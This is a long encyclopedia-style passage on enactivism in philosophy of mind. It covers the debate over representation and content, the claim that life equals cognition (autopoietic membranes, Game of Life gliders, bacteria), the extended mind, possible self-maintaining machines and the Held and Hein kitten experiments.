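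The brain can get rid of a prediction error in two ways. It can change the prediction to fit the input, as it does when estimating where the mug is, or it can move the body so that the input fits the prediction. To pick up the mug, the brain predicts the sensations the arm would produce if the hand were already there. At first this prediction is false, and the arm moves until it is true. Advocates call this active inference, and they hold that perceiving and acting are both ways of getting rid of prediction error.

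Enactivists accept the continuous loop but object to *m*, which stands for the mug's distance and can be inaccurate. The philosopher Andy Clark, who has done most to combine predictive processing with embodied cognition, has asked in print why he doesn't give up inner models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that he can't imagine how to manage without them. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, a doctoral thesis that tries to reconcile enactivism with its opponents, also treats a prediction as a representation of what the perceiver expects, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare with the input.

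Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld disagree. They point out that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century. A mathematician can describe one clock as "predicting" the other and reducing its error, but nobody thinks the clock contains a model of its neighbour. Bruineberg and colleagues see the brain as part of a similar but far more complicated coupling, which keeps an animal well adjusted to its surroundings without the brain having to work out what causes its sensations.

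The clocks show that a system can fit the equations without representing anything, but this doesn't settle whether a brain fits them only in the way a clock does. Once a clock is taken off the beam, it no longer has anything to do with the other. A rat's place cells, however, can run through a route while the rat stands still, which looks more like consulting a model than synchronizing with its surroundings. Some enactivists don't want the alliance anyway. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer think the free energy principle, the wider theory from which active inference comes, differs too fundamentally from their own approach, even when interpreted without representations.

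### Rupert's reconstruction of the enactive argument

Robert Rupert, a philosopher sympathetic to computational cognitive science, reviewed the 2010 book and found that many of its contributors dismissed the opposition with superficial jabs. To have something to evaluate, he assembled their main themes into a single argument, with the warning that not every contributor would accept every step. In outline it runs as follows:

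1. Cognition is for action, so cognitive science should concentrate on action.
2. The action that matters is a goal-directed exchange between a whole organism and its environment, driven by the organism's survival or health.
3. Each moment of this exchange depends on the details of earlier moments and on the setting.
4. The exchange often changes both the organism and the environment, and with them what the organism can do next.
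5. Action therefore largely determines the character of the exchange, including what the environment contributes to it.
6. An organism's cognitive world consists of such exchanges.

The conclusion is that action determines the nature of an organism's cognitive world, which is therefore not "pre-given".

Which hold a climber can reach next, for example, depends on where the last move left their feet. Years of climbing have strengthened their fingers and taught them to notice small ledges, and chalk from earlier climbs marks the route. A walker at the bottom looks at the same cliff and sees no way up. Rupert accepts the argument as advice to experimenters, who might well pay more attention to how organisms and environments change each other over time, but he doubts that it is a reason to abandon representations.

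Rupert's first objection is logical. Enactivists say both that cognition is for action and that it *is* action, but nothing can be for itself. A saw is for cutting wood, so the saw isn't the cutting. If cognition is for action, it must be at least partly distinct from the action it helps to produce, and it might help by building an encyclopaedic model of the world and consulting it when needed.

The best enactive reply comes from biology. In a bacterium, metabolism and the membrane serve each other, so each is both means and end. As Froese (2014) puts it in a review of Hutto and Myin's first book, an organism's being "is its own doing". An activity can then serve its own continuation, as when foraging keeps an animal alive to forage again. Rupert allows that some instances of cognition might serve others. This reply answers the logical complaint, but it doesn't decide between the two theories,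 because an animal could also keep itself going by consulting a model.

Rupert complains that enactivists are attacking a view few people hold, that minds have "complete representations of the outside world." One contributor to the book accuses orthodox cognitive science of assuming this. But in computational theories of vision, the brain discards most of what reaches the eye. In David Marr's 1982 theory, an early stage of vision slightly blurs the image and then marks where brightness changes most sharply. The result is something like a line drawing, without most of the original brightness values. The place cells that ignored the doors are another example of an incomplete representation.

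Enactivists can drop the word "complete" and keep most of their point. They can ask, of each thing a model is supposed to contain, why the animal needs to store it when it could look again. Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world can serve as its own best model, and Noë recalls that O'Regan independently described the world as an outside memory. This turns the objection into a question that researchers have to settle case by case. The fielder can keep looking at the ball, but a rat can't look at a well and see that it was the one with food in it yesterday. (Thought about things that are absent altogether is the hardest case for enactivists.)

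Finally, Rupert raises the difficulty that the tick posed for Stewart. An environment can help to construct a world only if it already exists, so an organism constructs only its own subjective world, the things in a single independent reality that matter to it. Rupert finds this claim plausible and interesting, but thinks a computationalist can accept it too.

Most enactivists accept that an independent environment exists. Noë wrote in 2004 that different animals live in different perceptual worlds but the same physical one. Others want to go slightly further. Hutto accused Weichold and Rucińska's version of enactivism of making the world depend on the mind, and in *Praxeological Enactivism vs. Radical Enactivism* (2022) they reply that they are looking for a middle way between realism and idealism. The most defensible version of this view is probably that some properties, such as being food,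 exist only in relation to an organism, and that "pre-given" is the wrong word for them. This seems true, but Rupert can agree with it, since a rat might represent "I can't climb that" as easily as it represents a block's height.

If these replies are right, the enactive picture of organisms and their worlds can survive Rupert's objections, but it doesn't refute representationalism. To refute it, enactivists need an argument against content itself.

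### The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and its sequel, *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin challenge philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of representation, one that explains how content arises using only things that natural science already recognises.

Such theories usually begin with information. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies reliably with the tree's age, so the rings carry information about the age whether or not anyone counts them. Information theory measures how closely two things vary together:

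*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the two outcomes occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. If a valley has a fire on half of all days, and smoke on exactly those days, smoke carries one bit of information about fire. It would carry none if smoke and fire occurred independently.

This kind of information differs from content in two ways. It is symmetrical, so the fire also carries one bit about the smoke, whereas a fire isn't about the sentences that describe it. It also can't be false, because smoke that sometimes appears without fire just carries less information about fire. Hutto and Myin sum this up as the principle that covariance does not constitute content, and they call the task of getting from covariance to content the "hard problem of content".

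Hutto and Myin think naturalists face an unpleasant choice. A theorist can stick to covariance, which is scientifically respectable but can't be true or false, or start with a richer kind of information that already has content and then have to explain where that content came from. Hutto and Myin prefer to conclude that basic minds have no content. In their view, perceiving things, keeping track of them and acting on them all involve a directedness at the world that they call "Ur-intentionality", but none of these activities represents the world in a way that could be true or false. They think content arrives with language and other social practices.

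The obvious response for a representationalist is to appeal to biological function. A heart that doesn't pump breaks no physical law, but it has still failed, because pumping is what hearts are for. Ruth Millikan and others have argued that representations can go wrong in a similar way. Their theories are called teleosemantics, and Mann and Pain (2021) defend Millikan's version against Hutto and Myin in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

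Millikan's version involves a sender, a signal and a receiver that have evolved to work together. In a frog, the visual system is the sender and the system that makes the tongue snap is the receiver. Snapping helps the frog only if there is food in front of it, so the signal that triggers the snap is supposed to correspond to food being there, and that is its truth condition. If a passing shadow sets off the signal instead of a fly, the signal is false, and its falsity explains why the frog catches nothing.

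Mann and Pain stress that this account does more than add a function to covariance. Suppose the frog's visual system misfires at random just as a fly happens to arrive. The signal is still true, because its truth depends on whether the fly is there, not on what caused the signal. A theory that relied only on reliable causes would have trouble explaining how a signal can be true by accident.

The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Because of a quirk in their eyes, the birds also avoid a harmless kind with red and green stripes. Haugeland thought biology gives us no grounds for saying that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, since normal birds of that species respond this way. Mann and Pain reply that he never rules out that the stricter standards he has in mind rest on functions, perhaps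 ones that come from learning or culture. Millikan's theory also seems to have a simpler answer. The function of the avoidance is to escape poison, and the striped butterflies aren't poisonous, so every bird that avoids one is making a mistake about poison, whether or not it also mistakes the stripes for yellow.

Hutto and Myin's more difficult objection is that natural selection does not distinguish between different descriptions of the same thing. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Thoughts present things in a particular way, and Hutto and Myin think content requires this. But if catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive, so did catching small nutritious things, and nothing in that history determines which of these the frog's signal represents. Noë similarly objects that animals said to have evolved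 to eat meat could equally be said to have evolved to eat unspoiled meat.

Mann and Pain answer that a theory of content has to allow for truth and falsity, which is a separate requirement from presenting things under a description. Millikan has her own account of the evening star that does without ways of presenting things. Mann and Pain also worry that the dispute might otherwise be purely verbal, since everyone agrees about how the frog works and that its tongue can miss. Millikan calls the signal false, while Hutto and Myin say that the frog's response has misfired.

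In a blog post about their second book, Hutto and Myin give two reasons for thinking the difference is real. First, the frog's abilities can be explained in full without mentioning truth, so mentioning it explains nothing more. Second, they say, biological functions provide standards for doing things successfully, but not for saying how things are. Standards for saying how things are require creatures who can commit themselves to getting things right, as speakers do. A child who calls a fox a dog is corrected even if the mistake does no harm, and eventually the child corrects other people.

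This account plausibly explains where our strictest standards of truth come from, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny content to everything else. The stimulated mice licked in the wrong part of the corridor because cells that normally correspond to one place were active in another. One can describe this without the word "false", but the explanation still relies on a mismatch between an inner state and the animal's real position, which is most of what representationalists meant. Soutif and Márquez, in *On Ur-intentionality*, likewise argue that removing content from function-based theories loses significant features of basic cognition.

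Miłkowski thinks Hutto and Myin's argument proves too much, because consistency should lead them to deny that language has content as well. That would be semantic nihilism, the view that nothing is ever true or false, which, if correct, could not itself be true. He also thinks naturalists solved the hard problem of content decades ago. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is impossible to solve only for people who restrict themselves to covariance and biological function, whereas their own account can also draw on other sciences, such as anthropology and developmental psychology. They still have to explain how people could have taken part in the first social practices without already having thoughts with content. They answer that Ur-intentionality was enough to get started. But they acknowledge that these are sketches, and the sketches don't yet offer a solution that teleosemanticists couldn't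 also adopt.

### Objections from other enactivists

Noë agrees that perception doesn't depend on pictures or sentences in the head, but thinks Hutto and Myin draw the wrong conclusion from this. In a 2021 paper, he starts from what he calls presence, the fact that the world shows up for us. When we look at a tomato, we see only the front, yet we experience a whole tomato with a back. Noë thinks this is because we know, in a practical way, how the view would change if we moved. An animal without language can likewise find out where the nuts are or notice a predator.

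Noë quotes Hutto and Myin's claims that basic responses involve no reference, truth or accuracy, and concludes that on their view nothing shows up for an animal limited to such responses. He argues that they infer "the experience of the sunset isn't of anything" from "no inner structures represent the sunset". This follows only if experiencing a sunset requires representing it inside the head, an assumption that enactivists are supposed to reject. Noë adds that language isn't fundamentally a system for representing facts, so Hutto and Myin concede too much there as well.

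They rejected the charge the same year in *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, and they had in fact said from the start that basic perception can be directed at the world and can feel like something. Noë is right that the absence of inner representations doesn't settle what an experience is like for the animal that has it. But his own view isn't obviously free of content. If perceiving a tomato involves practical knowledge of how it would look from the other side, it seems the knowledge could be wrong, for example if the tomato turned out to be a painted half-shell. Noë thinks the real task is to rethink what "content" could mean, and he doesn't claim to have finished it.

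Froese's review is friendlier. He thinks Hutto and Myin's attack on information-based theories succeeds, but that they offer little to replace them. They say that basic minds consist in an organism's skilled, interested dealings with the world, without saying what makes something an organism or gives it an interest. They give the brain, body and environment equal roles, which leaves it unclear why an animal has a point of view and its surroundings don't. They also describe simple robots and insects in much the same terms.

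Froese objects in particular to their reliance on evolutionary history. Natural selection may explain why an animal has a certain response, but only what is going on in the animal now can produce it. He recommends autopoiesis as the missing foundation, since a creature that has to keep itself going has something at stake in the present. This supplies an organism with an interest, but it doesn't help explain truth. A self-maintaining cell can do badly, but that is no closer to believing something false than a frog's missed snap is. Autopoietic enactivists say that the meaning involved in sense-making isn't content that can be true or false, so on content, at least, they are closer to Hutto and Myin than they appear in this dispute.

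### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to loosen the connection between content and inner representation. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, returns to the question of how creatures without content could have joined the practices that gave them content. He combines Gibson's psychology, in which animals perceive opportunities for action directly, with social norms whose function isn't to describe anything. A norm such as "we queue here" can be followed or broken without being true or false, so people might have had norms before they had statements. *Towards a Deflationary Biosemantics* (2026), by contrast, keeps semantic content in biology but detaches it from representation, and proposes autopoietic enactivism as the best framework for this view.

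Gonçalves thinks enactivists can accept representations if they follow the philosopher Frances Egan and separate the vehicle from the content. The vehicle is the physical state involved in the processing, such as a pattern of neural firing. The content is what scientists take that state to be about. Marr's theory, for example, specifies a mathematical operation on patterns of light. Scientists call the output "edges" because sharp changes in brightness in our surroundings usually come from the edges of things, and the label helps them see how the operation is useful. Egan thinks content is only this kind of label. If so, the hard problem of content disappears, since nobody has to explain how content arises in nature.

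This compromise is attractive, but it requires representationalists to give up more than enactivists do. The mouse in the virtual corridor would have licked in the wrong place even if no scientist had ever labelled its place cells. Egan can agree that the cells normally correspond to positions in the corridor, and that this correspondence helps to explain why the mouse usually gets its reward. A representationalist will then ask what more there is to content.

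## Whether life and cognition are the same thing

A rat has a mind, whether or not its place cells have content, and it is also alive. Stewart thought these were one fact, which he put as "Life = cognition". His slogan combines two claims, that everything alive is cognitive and that everything cognitive is alive, and each needs its own argument.

The slogan can mean that everything alive is cognitive, including grass, yeast and bacteria, or that everything cognitive is alive, so a machine couldn't think unless it also lived. Someone could accept either claim without the other. Many enactivists care more about a different idea, that life and cognition share an organisation. If so, the concepts that explain how a cell keeps itself going also explain, in a more elaborate form, how an animal perceives and acts. This could be true even if some living things had no cognition and some cognitive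 things weren't alive.

### From a slogan to a self-mending membrane

Stewart gave a talk called "Cognition = Life" in Paris in December 1991, at the first European conference on artificial life, a field that tries to understand living things by building or simulating systems like them. Harvey (2019), in *Neurath's boat and the Sally-Anne test*, remembers meeting him there. Harvey says that people at the earlier American conferences had tended to adopt the outlook of artificial intelligence and reason that if cognition is a form of computation, perhaps life is too. Stewart also connected life and cognition, but he started from life.

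If being alive is enough for cognition, then neurons can't be essential to it. Stewart's "Cognition without neurones" (1993) discusses adaptation, learning and memory in the immune system. After a measles vaccination, for example, the body keeps some immune cells that recognise the virus, so it responds faster when the real virus arrives. In 1996, Stewart returned to the claim that "Cognition = Life" in *Behavioural Processes* and drew out its implications for higher-level cognition.

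Then, in 2004, he and Paul Bourgine, who had organised the Paris conference with Varela, published an analysis in which the equation fails. They began with a mathematical model of a tiny closed membrane, whose chemistry Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni (2013), in *The embodied transcendental*, set out in detail:

1. Molecules of a substance A pass through the membrane from outside.
2. Inside, two molecules of A combine to make one molecule of B. The membrane's own components, C, catalyse this reaction.
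3. Each C eventually decays into D and drifts off, which leaves a hole.
4. When a B touches the edge of a hole, it turns into a C and fills part of the gap.

The three reactions are A + A → B, B → C and C → D. Suppose the membrane has a thousand C components and one in a hundred decays each second. Ten holes open every second, so the system needs at least ten B molecules a second to repair them, and at least twenty A molecules a second to make those. If the supply of A falls below this, the holes multiply. The membrane also has fewer catalysts left for making B, so repair slows further, and past a certain number and size of holes the system collapses.

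This membrane is autopoietic while it lasts, because its reactions make the boundary and the boundary makes the reactions possible. But when A runs short, it can't move to a place with more A or slow its own decay until conditions improve. It is like the cell that tolerates salt up to a limit and then dies.

Bourgine and Stewart wanted a definition of cognition that would mark this lack. They called a system cognitive if and only if what it senses triggers what it does, "in a specific way, so as to satisfy a viability constraint". A viability constraint is a limit that a system must stay within if it is to carry on. If *x*(*t*) is the system's state at time *t*, and *K* is the set of states in which it can continue, the constraint is

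*x*(*t*) ∈ *K* for every *t*

The membrane may satisfy this for a long time, but only because its reactions happen to run at suitable speeds. Nothing it senses leads it to act. A floor-cleaning robot that returns to its charger when it senses a low battery does use sensing to stay within *K*, although it makes none of its own parts. Bourgine's course summary *Autopoiesis and Cognition* concludes more generally that a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive, and vice versa.

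This supports about half of Stewart's slogan. He and Bourgine proposed that a system that is both autopoietic and cognitive is alive. They added cognition because they thought autopoiesis was insufficient for life, so everything alive is still cognitive. But the floor cleaner is cognitive and not alive, so cognition doesn't require life, and "Life = autopoiesis + cognition" would have been a more accurate slogan.

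Their definition also leaves unclear whose viability matters. An empty battery matters to the robot's owner, but the robot, like a thermostat, has nothing at stake. Enactivists who define sense-making in terms of autonomy and adaptivity avoid this problem, because only a system that would run down without its own activity counts as a sense-maker. But this builds something close to life into the definition of cognition.

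Thompson thinks the disagreement may be about terms. If "autopoiesis" requires a complex, self-organising metabolism, then the membrane is only a forerunner of autopoiesis, and the original equation still holds. That is a legitimate move, but it makes the equation depend on how demanding a definition one adopts. Khachouf and colleagues offer a more informative explanation. They think the membrane lacks cognition because it has no receptors or gates fitted to the chemical it needs, so nothing in its structure separates useful parts of its surroundings from irrelevant ones.

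### Vesicles, gliders and bacteria

Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi reached a similar result in the same year, using real chemistry. Luisi's laboratory worked with vesicles, bubbles of fatty molecules in water. In their example, the water contains a compound, S–S, made of two of these molecules joined together. The compound binds to the vesicle's wall and splits into its two halves, which become part of the wall. This happens faster as the wall grows. The vesicle grows until it divides into smaller ones, but in another version of the experiment it keeps a steady size.

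Bitbol and Luisi accepted that the vesicle is autopoietic, but denied that it is cognitive, because it has no metabolism that could select among the substances around it. They considered a cell's metabolism the lowest form of cognition. In terms they borrowed from the psychologist Jean Piaget, a cell assimilates when it takes in its usual food, and accommodates when it changes its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar substance. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for instance, hardly makes the enzymes for digesting lactose until it meets lactose and runs short of glucose. On this account, even a cell that can't move, such as a yeast cell in dough, is cognitive.

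Maturana and Varela had used the word "cognition" even more broadly, defining a system's cognitive domain as the set of all interactions it could undergo without ceasing to be the system it is. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (Beer, 2004) applies this definition to the glider, a five-square pattern that travels across a computer grid and is simple enough to analyse completely.

On the grid, a lit square stays lit if two or three of its eight neighbours are lit, and an unlit square lights up if exactly three are. After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one square further along a diagonal. Beer counted the unlit squares touching the five lit ones as part of the glider, because the pattern reproduces itself only if they start out unlit. Another 24 squares surround the glider, each lit or unlit, so its immediate surroundings can take 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, forms.

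In a later analysis, Beer tested all 16,777,216 situations. Of these, 16,683,428 destroy the glider whatever shape it is in. The glider survives the remaining 93,788 in at least one of its shapes, though it may turn or reverse direction. These fall into six classes according to their effect on the glider, and Beer compared the classes to Uexküll's Umwelt. An observer can distinguish nearly seventeen million situations, but the glider responds differently only to these six kinds, which bear no resemblance to "food" or "predator".

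By Maturana and Varela's definition, then, the glider has a cognitive domain if it is autopoietic at all. Beer acknowledged that this is an unusual and controversial use of "cognitive". He also questioned whether adaptivity has to be a separate ingredient. The glider alternates between a wedge shape, which can survive 72,440 of the possible surroundings, and a rocket shape, which can survive 22,496, so some of its states are safer than others without any added process of regulation. Di Paolo could fairly reply that being in a safer state is different from doing something to get there. Gaul has since extended the autopoietic analysis to Larger than Life, a family of grids in which each square responds to a wider neighbourhood.

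The simulated bacterium that Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo published in 2010 is closer to what enactivists have in mind. It has no separate food sensor. Its metabolism is a reaction in which a catalyst makes more of itself from resources in the water. The cell has to maintain the amount of catalyst, and that amount also steers the cell by influencing how often it tumbles.

The bacterium can respond sensibly even to a chemical its ancestors never encountered, because anything that feeds or blocks the reaction changes how it swims. In the floor cleaner, by contrast, an engineer has to connect the battery reading to the wheels. The model supports the idea that life and cognition can share an organisation, because a single process underlies both in this case. It doesn't show that they must, since a bacterium with separate sensors also finds its food. The model also assumes that the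 membrane already exists, so it represents only part of what a living cell does.

How many of these systems count as cognitive depends on the definition:

| System | Maturana and Varela: can interact without losing its identity as a self-producing system | Bitbol and Luisi: has a metabolism that selects what it uses | Bourgine and Stewart: senses and acts so as to stay viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mending membrane | Yes | Probably not | No |
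| Glider | Yes, if it is autopoietic | No | No |
| Yeast cell | Yes | Yes | Yes, if switching enzymes is an action |
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floor-cleaning robot | No | No | Yes |

Only the living cells satisfy all three, which may be why the slogan seemed natural to people who had thought mostly about cells.

### Discovery or definition

In his review of the 2010 book, Rupert argued that the enactivist claim that cognition is sense-making is true by definition, though it sounds like a surprising result. Enactivists define both "cognition" and "sense-making" as a certain kind of interaction that furthers an organism's life, so the claim only equates that interaction with itself. Rupert also thought the choice of words misled readers, who would naturally take "sense" and "significance" to refer to ideas or experiences.

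That water is H₂O was a real discovery, because people could already recognise water, as the stuff in lakes and rain, before anyone knew its chemistry. An enactivist would similarly have to start from things we already call perceiving, remembering and deciding, and show that they are forms of sense-making. Rupert found no attempt at this in the book.

Lyon and Keijzer offer a partial defence by comparing the habit of starting from human cognition to staining a specimen for the microscope. The Gram stain, a violet dye, sorts bacteria by their cell walls. It transformed bacteriology, but it also encouraged scientists to propose a major division among bacteria that didn't last. A concept of cognition modelled on human beings might likewise highlight some features and hide more important ones. This is a good reason not to treat everyday usage as the final authority, but it doesn't justify presenting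 a new usage as a finding.

Rupert's complaint applies less to Bourgine and Stewart than to the slogan. They state their definitions openly, and their definition of cognition doesn't mention self-production, so a biologist could investigate whether living things satisfy it. Swimming bacteria count as evidence. A dormant bacterial spore is a harder case. It may show almost no metabolism for years, then germinate when it meets certain amino acids or sugars. Those who think everything alive is cognitive must decide whether the spore is alive in the meantime, and whether being ready to germinate is enough for cognition.

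*Synthetic cell research* calls the thesis that life is a process of cognition controversial, and proposes exploring it by building cells of minimal complexity in the laboratory. Such cells could show how much chemistry a self-producing system needs before it begins to regulate itself, but they couldn't settle whether a system that does so should be called cognitive.

Harvey thinks equating life with cognition was a mistake from the beginning, though he suspects his position isn't far from Stewart's. Being alive is a property of an organism, while cognition covers the relationships between an organism and whatever concerns it in its world. A property of a thing can't be identical to its relationships with other things, any more than being an adult is the same as being someone's neighbour. Harvey still thinks that, loosely speaking, life and cognition entail each other, because we can't talk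 about what concerns an organism unless there is an organism with something to lose.

Stewart could accept most of this, because he can say that living is itself a way of relating to the world. But Harvey has a less demanding standard than most enactivists. He thinks we can speak, at least metaphorically, of threats to a cyclone, because it persists and can perish. He still finds cyclones too boring to call alive, since they learn little from what happens to them and have no evolutionary history. An enactivist would add that a cyclone does nothing to counter its weakening when it passes over cold water.

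### Do living things have purposes?

Harvey speaks metaphorically of what concerns a cyclone, but enactivists say literally that sugar has value for a bacterium. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that the theory of autopoiesis does not justify this literal claim. Maturana explained living things as we explain rivers and lightning, without purposes or choices. He held that they do what their structure makes them do, as every physical system does, and that only an observer sees goals in their behavior. When Varela and Thompson moved from autopoiesis to enaction, they added ideas from Jonas, who thought that we know life from the inside because we are alive ourselves.

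Villalobos and Ward point out that an arrow has a beginning, an end and a direction, while a circle has none of these. Enactivists insist that sensing and acting form a closed loop with no real starting point. But if the loop is a circle, nothing in it points from the organism to the environment, and the environment is just another part of the loop. An observer in the environment will naturally see the animal as directed towards it.

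Enactivists also point out that an organism interacts with only some features of its surroundings. Villalobos and Ward reply that the same is true of a candle flame, which depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon. Hot water takes up material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag. Since neither closure nor selectivity implies purpose by itself, enactivists need to explain why the two together should. Villalobos and Ward leave open that there may be such an explanation, and say that the enactive attitude to life might have some other justification.

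Their argument is convincing about the sensorimotor loop, which runs through the environment, but less convincing about the network of processes inside a cell. Di Paolo and Thompson's test for operational closure places the sugar supply outside that network, regardless of the observer's point of view. So a cell has a boundary that a circle lacks. Because the cell's processes would run down without one another, its activity can also succeed or fail at keeping them going.

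Villalobos and Ward set aside adaptivity, which is the enactivists' main reply to examples like the flame. But Maturana could describe even an adaptive cell without mentioning goals. A molecule binds, a pump starts, and the salt level falls. To show that the cell has a purpose, enactivists need the further premise that something which regulates itself in order to persist really has an interest in persisting. That premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the chemistry, and Maturana is consistent in rejecting it. Because he rejects it, he and Stewart could both say that living is cognition and mean rather different things.

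### Otto's notebook

In 1998, Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him as biological memory does for others, a view known as the extended mind hypothesis.

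The philosopher Michael Wheeler argued that enactivists can't hold both that life and cognition are the same thing and that the mind can extend beyond the body. If life and cognition are the same thing, a creature's cognition extends only as far as its living body does. An autopoietic system makes its own boundary, and the notebook that Otto relies on as his memory, in the best-known example of an extended mind, lies outside his. Enactivists would therefore have to give up one of the two claims, though many of them had expected the extended mind to fit well with their own view.

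Di Paolo answered in 2009 that the argument assumes cognition has a location. He regards cognition as a relation between an organism and its world, so looking for it inside the skin would be like looking for a car's speed inside the engine. The engine makes the speed possible, but the speed is a property of the car's movement relative to the road. He also denied that the organism and the cogniser have to coincide. Some water insects carry a bubble of air underwater, trapped by fine hairs on the body. As the insect uses up the oxygen, more diffuses in from the water, so the bubble works as a gill. The insect doesn't produce the bubble the way it produces its tissues, but the bubble changes what the insect can do to stay alive, and the insect regulates its use.

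Di Paolo's view answers Wheeler's charge that enactivists must confine the mind to the body. It gives supporters of the extended mind less than they wanted, though, because it treats Otto's notebook as something through which he deals with the world and not as part of his mind. Harvey dismisses the extended mind because he thinks it is a mistake to give cognition any location, which is much the same reason Di Paolo rejects Wheeler's argument.

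Di Paolo distinguishes the cogniser from its tools by looking for autonomy, which may exist at several overlapping levels. Otto's habit of writing things down and looking them up keeps his notebook up to date and would collapse without it. The habit, as a self-sustaining pattern, therefore includes the notebook, although Otto's living body does not. This seems a better test than whether the notebook resembles a memory, but it separates the cogniser from the living body more than "Life = cognition" suggests. Aguilera (2016), in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, similarly studies how autonomy can extend into an agent's behaviour, as distinct from the material production of its body. If such patterns are what matter, life and cognition may have the same organisation in different materials.

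### Machines

Most enactivists conclude that present-day artificial systems are not cognitive in their sense, however well they perform. Nothing is at stake for a theorem-proving program, for example, if its proof fails. This needn't exclude every possible machine. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a hypothetical solar-powered robot that seeks light when its charge is low, detects faulty parts, orders replacements, rejects incompatible ones and repairs its own shell. He thinks it would be minimally autopoietic, and points out that people also depend on outside supplies of things their bodies can't make, such as vitamins. An enactivist could object that most of the robot's parts would last without its activity. Schwitzgebel's suggestion of an acidic environment that constantly eats away the shell partly answers this objection. If someone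 built such a robot, enactivists would have good reason to take it seriously, and whether to call it alive would matter less than whether it had to keep itself going.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, relax the requirement of life further. They want to bring the enactive ideas of experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment into AI. They think reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, comes closest, though its designers still choose what counts as a reward. They don't insist that an artificial agent produce itself, and ask whether self-maintenance could mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. If looking after a battery were enough, the floor cleaner would qualify. An agent that had to keep repairing its hardware would be close to Schwitzgebel's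 robot. Maintaining learned competence would be the loosest requirement, because a program's skills, unlike a pianist's, don't fade when they go unused for years.

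## What experiments on perception and interaction show

Whether a self-repairing robot would count as cognitive depends largely on how one defines cognition. Enactivists also make the more testable claim that what we perceive depends on what we do. Most of the experiments they cite concern sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensations change as someone moves.

Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, separates the physics of a sensorimotor regularity from the use an animal makes of it. If a ribbon ties a baby's leg to a mobile above the cot, physics determines how far a given kick swings the mobile, whichever baby is kicking. The pattern of kicking that a particular baby develops is a habit. Researchers can work out the physics first and then ask which of the available regularities the animal relies on.

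Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues studied how honeybees fly through narrow gaps without hitting the sides. As a bee approaches a gap, the gap's edges spread apart in its view, and both eyes receive similar contrasts of light and dark. The researchers flew bees down a corridor and varied the markings on both walls. The bees steered by the markings' movement across their eyes, not by contrast. Recordings from the brain of an immobilised bee then matched the predictions of the team's motion-detector model.

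This is a productive way to do experiments, but a computationalist could run the same experiments. The last step is to find out how the bee's brain measures the motion, and a computationalist would call that measurement a representation.

### One kitten walks and another rides

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and walked around, while the other rode in a small gondola that bars and chains moved to match the walker's steps and turns. Both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the walker produced that movement with its own steps.

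Held and Hein then put each kitten on a narrow bridge with a shallow step down on one side and what looked like a steep drop on the other, under a sheet of glass. The walkers chose the shallow side every time, while the riders stepped down on either side more or less at random. The riders also did not put out their paws as a surface approached. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

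The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of Noë, dismissed the experiment in 2006. He argued that the riders might have lacked practice at walking near edges, and said that nobody had replicated the study. He added that babies who can't move around because of muscle wasting still develop a normal visual understanding of space. Barandiaran, in *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, replies that the walkers had no practice with edges either. A later experiment from the same laboratory also counts against Prinz's explanation. Kittens walked with only one eye uncovered and rode with only the other uncovered, and afterwards they could guide their movements by sight only with the eye they had used for walking. Because the same kittens were tested with each eye, practice at walking can't explain the difference.

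Barandiaran's evidence against the claim about replication comes from Pierre Buisseret and colleagues, who disabled some of the eye muscles of kittens raised in the dark. The kittens' visual cortex then lacked cells for lines at right angles to the missing movements. This makes sense because an eye that can only move sideways sweeps across vertical lines but slides along horizontal ones. These studies support a link between movement and the development of vision, but they aren't replications of Held and Hein's experiment. They may show only that cells develop for whatever sweeps across the retina, whether or not the animal causes the movement.

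Barandiaran says that the babies still move their eyes and heads, and that this is enough for them to learn how seeing changes with movement. But the riding kittens could move their eyes too. An enactivist could answer that the babies have all their waking hours to learn, while the kittens had three hours of light a day.

Representational theories also predict Held and Hein's result. Held himself thought that the brain stores correlations between its commands to the muscles and the changes in vision that follow. A kitten that doesn't command its own steps has nothing to correlate, so it can't learn how a step will change what it sees. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that vision develops from exposure alone, but not against inner models. Barandiaran concedes that the kittens may have had trouble connecting sight with action rather than seeing. He also concedes that perception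 could need movement to develop but not afterwards, much as a person may need a teacher to learn to read but can then read without one.

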